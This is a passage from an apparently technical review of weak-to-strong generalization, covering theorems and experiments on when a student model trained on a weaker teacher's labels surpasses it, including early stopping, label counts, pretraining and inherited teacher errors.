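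With 500 features, 2,000 labels, a noise variance of 1 and a true function with an average square of 1, a teacher trained without a penalty has a true error of about 0.333. A student with unlimited weak labels and a penalty of 1/3 multiplies each of the teacher's weights by 0.75, which lowers the error to 0.25. Training the teacher with the best penalty, 0.25, would have lowered its error to 0.236, so the student gets most of the improvement that the teacher missed by being trained without a penalty.

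A student with fewer weak labels than features has a harder task, because the labels do not determine all of the teacher's weights. Moniri and Hassani found that such a student can improve on its teacher only if the noise, the teacher's penalty and the numbers of labels satisfy a further condition, and the student's own penalty lies between two positive limits.

A student can beat even an optimally penalised teacher if it shrinks the right weights. In a second model, pretraining gives the student one direction in feature space that it penalises very little. This light penalty lowers the student's error, compared with ordinary ridge regression, by an amount proportional to ζ², where ζ is the correlation between that direction and the truth.

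With the numbers above and the optimally penalised teacher, their formula gives:

| Correlation with the truth, ζ | Error, extreme penalty on other directions | Error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 0.8 | 0.396 | 0.202 |

The teacher's error is 0.236, so a student that relies entirely on a slightly wrong direction does much worse than its teacher, while one that relies on it moderately does somewhat better. The 0.056 in the first row comes from the teacher's penalty, which on average shrinks the true weight to 0.764 of its correct size. The student removes the random errors in all other directions but keeps this shortfall of 0.236, whose square is 0.056.

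### Errors in features the student does not share

A student doesn't need a penalty if it lacks some of the features in which its teacher errs. *Discrepancies Are Virtue*, a 2025 paper by Dong and colleagues, studies this case. According to Moniri and Hassani, it covers linear models whose errors come almost entirely from variance and finds that students improve when their features have a lower intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions a model needs for the task.

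Suppose the teacher uses 100 features and its random error in each one adds 0.001 to its error, for a total of 0.1. The student has 20 of these features, and the true function depends only on those 20. With unlimited weak labels, the student reproduces only the teacher's errors in those 20 features, so its error is 0.02.

With a limited number of weak labels, the teacher's errors in the other 80 features act as label noise. If all the features are independent and Gaussian, a student with 30 further features of its own reaches an error of about 0.029 when trained on 500 weak labels. More labels would average this noise away, but the errors in the shared features would remain. A student with all 100 of the teacher's features would reproduce all of the teacher's error.

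A larger model's extra features therefore don't help against this kind of error. Its advantage has to come from needing fewer directions for the task, and good pretraining might reduce that number. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five pretrained vision models and found that those that did better on a task also needed fewer dimensions to keep 90% of their performance. This pattern fits the theory, though the sample is small.

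The assumption that variance dominates is harder to defend, because bias made up most of the loss in the language models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned. Filtering out random error can explain only part of the improvement in such models.

### The quadratic limit

In a random-feature network, each neuron computes a fixed random function of the input, and training sets only the weights that combine the neurons' outputs. The network's strength is its width, the number of neurons. Medvedev and colleagues (2025) studied a narrow random-feature teacher and a much wider student. The teacher has the best possible output weights for its neurons, so its only error comes from having too few neurons. The student's output weights start at zero, and it trains on the teacher's predictions for a chosen length of time.

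They proved that when the truth has an average square of 1, the student's error can at best be of the order of the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's could be about 0.01, but not 0.001.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derived the same limit from formulas for the errors of large networks. Split the truth into independent components, with eⱼ the share of its average square in component j. Averaged over the choice of random neurons, the teacher reproduces only part of each component and misses a fraction sⱼ. The formulas then give

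$$\text{teacher error}=\sum_j e_j s_j, \qquad \text{student error}\;\ge\;\sum_j e_j s_j^2\;\ge\;\Big(\sum_j e_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

Each component contributes eⱼsⱼ to the teacher's error. Of this, eⱼsⱼ² is squared bias, and the rest is variance from the particular neurons the teacher received. Stopping the student's training early can remove the variance but not the bias. The last step holds because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

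If the truth has one component and the teacher misses a tenth of it, the teacher's error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance. The best possible student removes all the variance, leaving an error of 0.01. If training continues indefinitely, the student also copies the variance and ends up with the teacher's error.

### When to stop training

Oliveira and Paquette studied when a student reaches the limit, using inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and neurons with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. They classified target functions by degree. Degree 1 is linear, degree 2 is quadratic, and functions of higher degree vary more rapidly over the sphere. The student learns low-degree functions first, and learning a function of degree k takes time of order d^(k+1), ignoring logarithmic factors.

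Suppose the target has a single degree k and the teacher has d^α neurons, where d is the input dimension. If α is greater than k, the teacher's error is of order d^(−(α−k)), and a student stopped just after it has learned degree k has an error of order d^(−2(α−k)), the square of the teacher's. With 100 input dimensions, a quadratic target and a million neurons, the teacher's error is about 0.01 and the student's is about 0.0001, ignoring constants. If the teacher has too few neurons for the target, both errors stay large no matter when the student stops training.

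The teacher's random errors lie mostly in patterns close to the highest degree it can represent. A student that stops between the target's degree and this limit learns the target before it copies most of the errors. For a quadratic target and a teacher with d⁵ neurons, whose error is of order d⁻³, the results are:

| Highest degree learned before stopping | Order of student's error | Value if d = 10, ignoring constants |
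|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | d⁻⁶ | 0.000001 |
| 4 | d⁻⁵ | 0.00001 |
| 6 | d⁻³ | 0.001 |

The ReLU network has no patterns of degree 3 or 5. Stopping training too early does severe harm here, while stopping somewhat late still leaves a large improvement. The right time to stop depends on the target's degree, which may be unknown when correct labels are missing.

A target with several components may have no ideal stopping time. Suppose the quadratic target also contains a small degree-4 component that makes up a share of order d⁻⁵ of the target's average square. If the student stops after learning degree 2, it misses this component, which leaves an error of order d⁻⁵. If it trains long enough to learn the component, it also copies teacher errors of order d⁻⁵. Either way, the student does not reach the quadratic limit of d⁻⁶, though it still does far better than its teacher.

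The outcome is worse if the teacher cannot represent part of the target at all. If the teacher has only d³ neurons and the degree-4 component has a share of order 1/d, the teacher's error has two parts, both of order 1/d: its error on the quadratic component, and the degree-4 component, which it misses almost entirely. Early stopping can remove most of the first part. But the weak labels contain almost no information about the missing component, so the best student's error is also of order 1/d. The student therefore improves on its teacher by at most a constant factor, however large d becomes.

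Wu, Zhang and colleagues found the same obstacle in linear regression. Even with unlimited weak labels, the student doesn't learn any part of the truth that it could represent but its teacher cannot. Their student starts from zero, so it has no prior knowledge of that part.

Oliveira and Paquette's positive results are less secure than the limit because they rest on the unproven assumption that the formulas accurately describe real ReLU networks of this kind, though simulations with 8, 16 and 28 input dimensions matched the formulas closely. The student is also infinitely wide and trains on unlimited weak labels.

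### How many weak labels to use

Limiting the number of weak labels can have the same effect as stopping training early. In the analysis by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, the student uses each label once, so more labels mean longer training. The student copies all of the teacher's error in the directions it has learned, but only a small fraction in the others. If the truth lies in a few strong directions, there is a best number of labels, beyond which the student mostly learns noise.

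*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) showed that a shortage of labels can by itself let a student filter out its teacher's random errors. The teacher and student are linear models with the same p features and the same training rule. Both train without a penalty until they fit their labels exactly. When several sets of weights fit, training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

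With at least p weak labels, only the teacher's weights fit, so the student copies the teacher exactly. With m < p labels, the student keeps only the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by its training inputs. This projection tends to keep more of the weight on strong features, because the inputs vary most along them.

For example, suppose two features have average squares of 9 and 1, the true weights are (1, 0) and the teacher's are (1, 1), so the teacher's error is 1. If the student sees a single input, (3, 1), with the teacher's label of 4, the smallest weights that fit are (1.2, 0.4), and the student's error is 0.52. But if the input had been (0, 1), the student would have learned (0, 1), with an error of 10.

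The projection removes truth and noise together, so the outcome depends on how quickly the features weaken. If they were all equally strong, the student would keep the same expected share of each, and it could gain on average only if its teacher did worse than always predicting zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the i-th feature has an average square of i^(−α) and that the true weights are random and equally large on average. They simulated 400 features and a teacher with 200 noisy labels:

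| Decay, α | Label noise variance | Numbers of weak labels at which the student improved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | above about 17 |
| 1.8 | 2 | the whole range below 400 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | above about 38 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 or 2, and above about 29 |

In every row, the gain falls to zero as the number of labels approaches 400. Zeinalpour and Najafi describe the useful range as intermediate, but the table shows that it can be wide. Their theory implies that when α is between 1 and 2 and both m and p are large, any fixed ratio m/p below 1 produces a gain. When α is a little above 2, the ratio must exceed a critical value, which was about 0.084 in the last two rows.

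When the student has more capacity than the teacher, the gain can disappear and then return as the number of weak labels grows. In a second model, the correct output depends on 5% of the input coordinates, and the teacher and student each use their own random combinations of all the coordinates. With 400 coordinates, 16 combinations for the teacher and 320 for the student, the theory predicts a gain for roughly 45 to 143 weak labels, no gain from there up to about 649, and a gain again beyond that.

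In the first range, the shortage of labels filters out the teacher's error. In the last, the student's limited number of features filters it out, and extra labels only make the student's fit more stable. In between, as the number of labels passes the student's number of features, least-squares fits become very unstable. So using fewer weak labels does not always help, even within this simple model.

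Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues of distillation in language models, in which adding more teacher labels eventually removed the student's advantage. The linear theory predicts this pattern when labels are the bottleneck, although the study didn't test that explanation.

### Does the improvement grow with more data?

A scaling law describes how error falls as data grows, typically as n^(−c) for n labels. Halving the error at every n is useful but leaves the exponent c unchanged. With a larger exponent, the relative advantage grows without limit as n increases.

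*High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) compares a student trained on teacher labels with the same student trained on the same number of correct labels. The setting is linear regression without a penalty, with more features than labels. The student can do better with the teacher's labels. This is because training shrinks the weights when labels are scarce, even without a penalty, and a suitable teacher can compensate by exaggerating the strong features.

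With 200 labels and features whose average squares fall as 1/i², their formulas imply that the best teacher exaggerates roughly the first 127 weights and reduces the rest. If a teacher can only keep or drop each true weight, it should keep about the first 198. A teacher with fewer features can therefore be more useful than one that keeps all the true weights. But even the best teacher leaves the exponent unchanged, and the advantage disappears when there are more labels than features.

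Ildiz and colleagues also trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the predictions of three small networks for CIFAR-10 images. The student always beat its teacher but never matched a ResNet-50 trained on correct labels. They suggest that real weak teachers do not drop the right features.

In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the exponent can improve from teacher to student. This is compatible with the earlier result because they compared the student with its teacher, not with a student trained on correct labels, and allowed both models a ridge penalty. If variance dominates the teacher's error and the teacher is not optimally tuned, some choice of penalty, width and number of weak labels gives the student a better exponent. The exponent can also improve in some cases where bias dominates.

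In the extreme case, the teacher's penalty is so small that more data doesn't reduce the teacher's error. For one typical target, the error of a well-tuned student still falls as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of correct labels the teacher trains on, so a thousand times as many labels cut the student's error by a factor of 100. Wu, Chen and colleagues proved these rates for formulas that approximate the true errors. Their guarantee that the approximation is accurate covers only some settings, because it can be too loose when the student's error is very small.

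The exponent improves only if the "strong" student effectively fits fewer features than its teacher, which can result from a larger penalty, fewer labels or a smaller width. No student can improve on the exponent of an optimally tuned teacher, a result that extends Moniri and Hassani's finding for ordinary ridge regression.

Yet Oliveira and Paquette's student squares the error of a teacher with the best possible weights. It can do so because the teacher has unlimited correct labels but too few neurons, and a wider student can average out the resulting errors. The optimally tuned teacher of Wu, Chen and colleagues, by contrast, has enough neurons but a limited number of noisy labels, and a student that sees only its predictions has no further information about the truth.

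## What must the student already know from pretraining?

Weak labels can also help by showing a student which of its existing skills to use. Suppose a student has learned two ways to sort film reviews in pretraining, by sentiment and by length. Its sentiment rule is perfect, and its teacher labels sentiment correctly 60% of the time. On 1,000 reviews, the sentiment rule will agree with about 600 of the weak labels. The length rule will agree with about 500 if length is unrelated to sentiment and to the teacher's mistakes. A student that keeps the rule with more agreement will choose sentiment and make no errors, even though about 400 of the weak labels are wrong.

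Without a sentiment rule from pretraining, the same student would have learned to rely on length. Theories of this kind therefore depend on what the student learned in pretraining, and they differ widely in how much they assume.

### A teacher that is barely better than guessing

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that a student can become almost perfect even when its teacher is close to guessing. Benign overfitting means that a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well on new inputs.

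Their data follow a spiked covariance model, in which a few favoured features vary much more than the rest. The correct label is the sign of one favoured feature. The teacher uses a subset of the student's features, and its favoured features stand out less. Both models are linear and fit their labels exactly with the smallest possible weights, as in the model of Zeinalpour and Najafi. The student could represent its teacher perfectly, so limited capacity doesn't prevent it from copying the teacher.

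Suppose the teacher trains on n correct labels and the student on n^u weak ones. The student has n^p features, of which n^r are favoured. A favoured feature has a variance of about n^(p−b), and the others have a variance of about 1. Write p′ and b′ for the teacher's values of p and b. As n grows, the teacher's accuracy falls to 50% if p′ + 1 < 2b′. Within the range that the theorem covers, the student's error goes to zero if

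$$u \;>\; b' - \min\{\,1-r,\;\; p+1-2b\,\},$$

and its accuracy falls to 50% if u is below this threshold.

For example, let n = 1,000, p = 2, r = 0.4, b = 1.4, p′ = 1.8 and b′ = 1.5. The student then has a million features, including about 16 favoured ones with a variance of about 63. The teacher has about 250,000 features, and its favoured ones have a variance of only about 8. Ignoring constants, the student does no better than chance with fewer than about 8,000 weak labels and succeeds with more. With correct labels, it would need only about 250. The theorem covers only up to about 16,000 weak labels in this example. Wu and Sahai expect the student to copy its teacher when there are far more labels than features.

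The proof splits the student's score on a new input into two parts. One is the true feature multiplied by S, which Wu and Sahai call its survival. The other is independent noise multiplied by C, the contamination. The student's accuracy is then

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{S}{C}.$$

A ratio of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 53%, a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. The teacher's weights contain a small amount of the true feature and many small errors spread over other features. Because the true feature varies so much in the student's representation, the student can learn it from relatively few labels, which are too few for it to learn the scattered errors as well.

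This advantage would disappear if the student favoured the true feature no more than its teacher does. Wu and Sahai's condition would then fail for every number of weak labels in the theorem's range, which also means that a model cannot improve by training on its own labels. The student has too few unlabelled training inputs to find the favoured features by looking for the directions of greatest variance, so the emphasis on those features has to come from pretraining.

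In simulations with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually with more weak labels, without the sudden jump that the theorem describes for very large n. Wu and Sahai add that the jump from guessing to perfect accuracy depends on the answer matching a favoured feature exactly. Real tasks rarely meet this condition, so Wu and Sahai expect the change to be between two intermediate levels of accuracy.

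### Choosing among skills the student already has

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the student already has the complete skill. It treats a pretrained language model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas. The model answers each question according to one concept, drawn with some probability. Fine-tuning should move all the probability to the desired concept. The teacher uses this concept too, but answers less accurately.

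In the mathematical version, each concept is a linear function, and the concepts' weight vectors are orthonormal. Suppose there are two concepts, with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the first is the desired one. The pretrained student averages them equally, so its weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and its error is 0.5. The teacher's weights are (0.6, 0, 0.8), and its error is 0.8.

Plain fine-tuning with some pull towards the pretrained weights produces a weighted average of the teacher and the pretrained student. The best such average puts two thirds of the weight on the pretrained student and has an error of 0.4. This is lower than either model's error, but more data cannot bring it to zero because both models are biased. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, for every strength of the pull, the error has a lower bound that more data cannot remove.

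Their alternative, label refinement, works in three steps:

1. Put some of the teacher's questions and answers in the prompt of the unmodified student.
2. Ask the student to answer the remaining questions in the same way.
3. Fine-tune the student on its own new answers.

The student uses the examples in the prompt only to identify the concept. In the toy problem, the teacher's weights are closer to the first concept than to the second, so with enough examples the student will answer with (1, 0, 0), which has no error.

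For d input dimensions, noise variance σ² and N refined labels, the student's expected error is at most of order

$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{N}+\sum_{k\neq k^*}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\,e^{-m c^2/(36\sigma^2)},$$

where k* is the desired concept, α_k is the pretrained probability of concept k, m is the number of examples in the prompt and c is the inner product between the teacher's weights and the desired concept's. With σ² = 0.1 and c = 0.6, as in the toy problem, 50 examples reduce the exponential to 0.007. If c were 0.3, the same reduction would take 200 examples. The theorem also assumes that the student treats the examples in its prompt as independent, which Somerstep and colleagues call a strong assumption.

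Refinement can increase the error if the student lacks the concept. If both models stay the same but the truth is (0, 0, 1), the teacher's error is now only 0.4. The student still takes the first concept to be the intended one, so refinement produces (1, 0, 0), with an error of 2. To exclude this case, Somerstep and colleagues assume that the truth is a weighted average of the student's existing concepts. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that refined labels can also remain biased, and proposes estimating the concepts and their proportions separately.

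#### Pirates and mathematics

Somerstep and colleagues tested refinement by having small models teach GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, one teacher, Falcon 7B, answered "John Wayne" in a pirate voice. With pirate examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, Paul Newman, in the same voice.

They also compared refinement with two other methods on GPT-4o mini. In bootstrapping, the teacher trains GPT-3.5, which then trains GPT-4o mini. The other method pairs each question with both the teacher's answer and the student's own, as a rough substitute for the confidence term of Burns and colleagues. GPT-4o graded the answers to 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, from 1 to 10. Each cell gives the score for content, then the score for style:

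| Teacher | Refinement | Bootstrapping | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.33 / 7.99 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.07 / 7.70 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.07 / 7.85 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 |
| Falcon 7B | 7.58 / 5.70 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 |

Bootstrapping usually taught the style but badly damaged the content. Training on both answers preserved most of the content, but the student learned much less of the style. Refinement did reasonably well on both style and content. However, the task suits the theory very well, because the student already had the facts and could imitate a pirate.

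Mathematics is a harder test. When GPT-3.5 was the student, plain training on weak labels failed with all three teachers on two sets of problems, and often made the student much worse than before. Training on refined labels improved the student. For GPT-4o mini, training on refined labels worked better than plain training but improved little on what the model could already do.

Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats both the teacher's performance and its own performance before fine-tuning. This requirement is sensible when the student can already do the task. A student with a new final layer has no earlier performance to beat, so the teacher remains the natural comparison.

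Somerstep and colleagues' pessimism about plain training is compatible with Wu and Sahai's theorem because the two models differ in what stops the student from copying the teacher. In Somerstep and colleagues' model, the student has enough labels to learn the teacher's whole function, and the only thing that counters this is a pull towards pretrained weights that are themselves wrong. In Wu and Sahai's model, the student has far fewer labels than features, and pretraining has made the right feature the easiest to learn.

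### Learning an easy feature without losing a hard one

A task can also require some skills the teacher can supply and others it cannot. Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This requires vocabulary and grammar, which are specific to that language but fairly easy to learn. It also requires logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, so a student might already have it from pretraining.

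Their model is a multi-index model, meaning that the answer depends on the input only through a few directions. Here there are two:

$$y=g_{\text{easy}}(x\cdot\beta_{\text{easy}})+g_{\text{hard}}(x\cdot\beta_{\text{hard}}).$$

How hard a direction is to learn depends on its function's information exponent. For standard Gaussian inputs, this is the lowest degree among the nonconstant terms in the function's Hermite expansion. The function z has exponent 1 because it is linear. The function z² − 1 has exponent 2 because it is symmetric around zero and so has no linear trend. In Moniri and Hassani's model, the easy function has exponent 1 and the hard one has a higher exponent.

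The teacher is a two-layer network with random initial weights, and its first layer takes one gradient step on correct labels. That step depends mainly on the average of the label y times the input x, which picks up linear trends. If y = z₁ + (z₂² − 1), where z₁ and z₂ are the components of x along the easy and hard directions, this average is exactly the easy direction. The teacher therefore learns the easy direction and misses the hard one.

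The student's initial weights already contain the hard direction. Moniri and Hassani proved that after one gradient step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights partly align with both directions. If pretraining had not included the hard direction, the student would have no source for it, since the teacher never learned it.

Much of this result is built into its assumptions. The student starts with the exact hard direction, and the theorem shows that one step doesn't erase it. Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget it. The theorem covers only the first layer's weights, so it does not show that the student's final predictions are better than the teacher's.

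### How close must the student start?

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao and colleagues ask how accurate the student's starting direction must be. The correct output for an input x is f(v*·x), where v* is a single direction and f has an information exponent of at least 3, so it has no linear or quadratic trend. The teacher uses the same f with a somewhat wrong direction.

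In this setting, a student that starts from a random direction fails even with correct labels if the number of labels is only proportional to the number of dimensions d. Its initial correlation with v* is of order 1/√d, which is too small for training to amplify above the noise. With 10,000 dimensions, the correlation is about 0.01, so the student starts at an angle of more than 89 degrees from v*.

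Yao and colleagues represent pretraining by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this direction is close enough to v*, the student starts in what they call the effective region. There, the average gradient pulls the student towards the truth strongly enough to limit the effect of the teacher's bias. After T steps, the student's expected squared distance from v* is, apart from a term that vanishes as d grows, at most

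$$a_T\,D_0+(1-a_T)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right),\qquad a_T=\Big(1-\frac{\delta\mu}{d}\Big)^T.$$

D₀ is the squared distance from v* to the edge of the region, and μ measures the strength of the pull. δG and φ limit what training can achieve. δG reflects the step size and gradient noise, while φ bounds how far the teacher's mistakes can shift the average gradient. As training continues, the weight a_T shrinks and the bound moves from D₀ towards the smaller value in brackets. The theorem requires a small step size and a teacher whose bias is small relative to μ.

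The guaranteed region is small. For three example functions, its radius ranged from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the true direction, although in simulations students succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away. The inputs must also vary more along the pretraining direction than along others, with about 5.5 times as much variance when there are ten unlabelled inputs per dimension and the region is 5.7 degrees. If the task depends on a direction with less variance, PCA finds the wrong direction and the guarantee doesn't apply.

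The bound is weaker evidence that the student surpasses its teacher. A teacher inside the effective region fits its own labels perfectly, so the average gradient at the teacher is zero. Yao and colleagues' inequality then limits the teacher's squared distance from the truth to φ²/μ², while the student's eventual bound includes 2φ²/μ². The theorem can therefore guarantee that the student is closer to the truth than the teacher only if the teacher lies outside the region.

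#### Snapshots of real pretraining

The language-model evidence is more direct. Besides the 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B, Yao and colleagues tested 317 snapshots of OLMo-7B, using one-billion-parameter versions of both models as teachers. They trained a linear final layer on frozen features to predict preferences about harmlessness and helpfulness. The effect appeared late in OLMo, as it had in Pythia, and in both families the students' accuracy eventually levelled off with some fluctuation.

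They also measured how well a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concepts from each snapshot's features. For Pythia on harmlessness, this measure explained about 90% of the variation in student performance (R² ≈ 0.90) and predicted success better than pretraining loss. This supports the view that the student's success depends on which concepts pretraining has made easy to read, although a strong relationship is unsurprising because the student was itself a linear layer on those features.

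### Finding a feature within a known region

A student may know roughly where a feature lies without knowing the feature itself. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies reward models that add up scores for several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in a d-dimensional space. From pretraining, the student knows that the target task's direction lies in a particular s-dimensional subspace, where s is smaller than d. The teacher is a small network that has already learned the target task accurately.

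The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in this subspace and has the teacher score them. It then limits the size of each score y, replaces it with y·eʸ, and trains on the result. This transformation exposes patterns that are otherwise hard to detect. For example, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 has an information exponent of 4, so the pull towards the right direction is initially proportional to the cube of the student's alignment with it. The transformed score also contains a quadratic pattern, which makes the pull proportional to the alignment itself. With s = 128, the typical starting alignment is about 0.09, so the initial pull becomes about 128 times stronger, ignoring constants.

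Awano and Suzuki proved that a constant fraction of the student's target neurons then learn the direction in about s^(3/2) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. If s is 128 dimensions, that is roughly 1,450 steps, regardless of d. Ordinary fine-tuning on inputs from the whole space would take about d²s steps to learn the same function, or 134 million if d is 1,024.

If the subspace contained no part of the target direction, the student's generated inputs would not vary along that direction. The student could then learn nothing about it from the teacher's scores, however many it requested.

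Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger than the teacher because it learns the target feature and also keeps its features for other tasks, which the specialised teacher never had. Those features survive if the other tasks have enough neurons, or a small enough weight in the reward, relative to the target task. Their theorem does not show that the student becomes more accurate than the teacher on the target task. It requires the teacher's errors to be at most of order 1/√s already, and those errors limit the accuracy it guarantees for the student.

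Ordinary fine-tuning can destroy those features. Awano and Suzuki proved that neurons for a related task may turn towards the target direction before the target task's neurons have learned it. In a simulation with two tasks whose directions had a correlation of 0.3, ordinary fine-tuning on the target task's true function moved the other task's neurons to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction. With their method, those neurons barely moved, and the target neurons that started with enough alignment reached about 0.95.

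This comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the two methods also use different inputs and only one transforms the scores. Correct scores on the same generated inputs might work at least as well. Awano and Suzuki acknowledge that regularization could probably prevent the forgetting, and that they did not analyse the student's final layer. They tested the theory only on synthetic data.

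### A student that starts from nothing

Pretraining isn't always necessary. *From Linear to Nonlinear*, by Oh, Song and Yun, analyses a student that starts from small random weights and learns a feature its teacher cannot represent. The student's advantage comes from its architecture and the data.

Each input consists of three patches, like pieces of an image. Two contain signals about the correct label and the third contains noise. An easy signal always looks the same for a given label, while a hard signal can appear as ν or −ν. The teacher is a linear convolutional network, which applies one linear filter to every patch and adds the results. Its responses to ν and −ν are therefore opposite, and it is right exactly half the time on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student is a two-layer ReLU network, which can use one filter for ν and another for −ν.

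As in the overlap theory of Shin and colleagues, the student needs inputs that contain both easy and hard signals to learn the hard signals. The theorem therefore requires these inputs to be common enough relative to inputs with only hard signals.

When data are scarce, the student fits all its weak labels, mostly by memorising the noise patches. Whether it also learns the hard signals depends on

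$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\lVert\nu\rVert^4}{\sigma^4 d},$$

where n is the number of weak labels, p_b is the share of inputs with both signals, ‖ν‖ is the strength of the hard signals, σ is the noise level and d is the size of a patch. Above a certain constant, overfitting is benign and the student's error is close to zero. Below a smaller constant, overfitting is harmful and the error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs. Halving the share of inputs with both signals means that the student needs four times as many labels.

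When data are abundant, the student learns the signals before it memorises the noise, so at a suitable early stopping time it gives the correct answer on every training input. Further training can make it worse because the correct labels, which it already fits well, have little influence on the updates, while the wrong labels on hard-only inputs have a large influence and push against what it has learned. The paper proves the early success, but it shows the later harm only in experiments and explains it informally.

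A synthetic experiment showed all three outcomes. Hard-only inputs made up 30% of the data, and the teacher's accuracy was 85.1%, almost exactly what the theory predicts. With 75 weak labels, where the expression above is about 0.5, the student fitted every label but did no better than its teacher. With 2,000 labels, where the expression is about 13.5, the student fitted its labels and beat the teacher. With 20,000 labels, the student became nearly perfect early in training and then got worse.

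The evidence from images of handwritten digits is less clear. Oh, Song and Yun paired digits that were both odd or both even, dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard signals, and added noise around the edges. The models had to tell odd pairs from even ones. These are the average accuracies over five runs, with the student's standard deviation in brackets:

| Weak labels | Teacher | Student | Gain |
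|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 | 84.62 (3.95) | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93 | 88.34 (1.28) | 2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 | 88.46 (2.85) | 2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69 | 87.44 (2.73) | 0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 | 86.55 (1.22) | 0.69 |

The average gain rises and then falls, as the theory would suggest for students trained for a long time. But only the gain at 1,000 labels is larger than the student's standard deviation, so five runs are too few to establish the pattern.

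## Which of the teacher's mistakes does the student inherit?

A student cannot work out from the weak labels alone which of them are wrong. Suppose that 10% of film reviews are sarcastic and the teacher labels all of these positive. Those labels are wrong if the task is to detect the reviewer's opinion, but right if it is to detect positive wording. The weak labels are the same in both cases, so a given student trained on them will give the same answers.

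Call the two candidate truths f₁ and f₂. On a yes-or-no question where they differ, any answer is right under one and wrong under the other. The student s therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(s,f_1)+\mathrm{err}(s,f_2)\;\ge\;P(f_1\neq f_2)=10\%.$$

The student's errors under the two truths add up to at least 10%, so at least one of them is 5% or more. If training is partly random, the same holds for its average error. More weak labels or a larger student would not change this. The student could have an error of 5% under both truths, or it could match one truth exactly and have an error of 10% if the other is correct.

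The teacher might also be right about everything, and then any disagreement with it would be a mistake. The weak labels cannot rule this out, so every theorem that guarantees a gain must rule it out by assuming some link between the truth and what the student brings to training. The misfit theorems assume that the student class contains the truth. The expansion theorems assume that inputs the student treats alike mostly have the same correct label. Wu and Sahai assume that pretraining has emphasised the feature that determines the answer. Theories of random error assume that the truth lies mainly in patterns the student learns early or shrinks little, and they do not guarantee any gain on parts of the target that the teacher cannot represent.

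### Random flips and learnable errors

Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of a teacher's errors matters when its accuracy stays the same. Their teachers and students were linear classifiers, trained on the features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for SciQ, a set of science questions. Each teacher used only the first k features. Its students used those features and more, so they could reproduce the teacher exactly. The teachers learned from 10,000 correct labels and then labelled another 13,000 questions.

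The students barely improved on their teachers. They also agreed with their teachers on test questions much more often than the teachers were right. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right, so the extra agreement shows that the students had learned their teachers' errors.

Burns and colleagues flipped some of the correct labels at random to match each teacher's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became far more accurate than the labels. If 30% of labels are random flips, the correct answer is still the most likely label for every question, so the best way to predict the labels is to learn the task.

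A third version added random flips to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy this teacher had before the flips, removing the added noise but keeping the teacher's own mistakes.

The pattern of errors also mattered in full fine-tuning. For several language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared a real teacher's labels with five artificial sets of labels that were equally accurate. They created each set by flipping correct labels in a different way: at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently right. Recovery varied widely between the sets. Students quickly learned to reproduce the flipped labels on long prompts, but they often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random. With a real teacher's labels, they often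 improved at first and then began to learn the teacher's errors.

In the most extreme test, every prompt included a sentence stating the teacher's answer, which made copying trivial. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real improvement.

Wu and Sahai's theorem showed that a student that can copy its teacher's errors doesn't always do so. Whether it inherits an error depends on how easily it learns that error compared with the task.

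### Does similarity between the models predict improvement?

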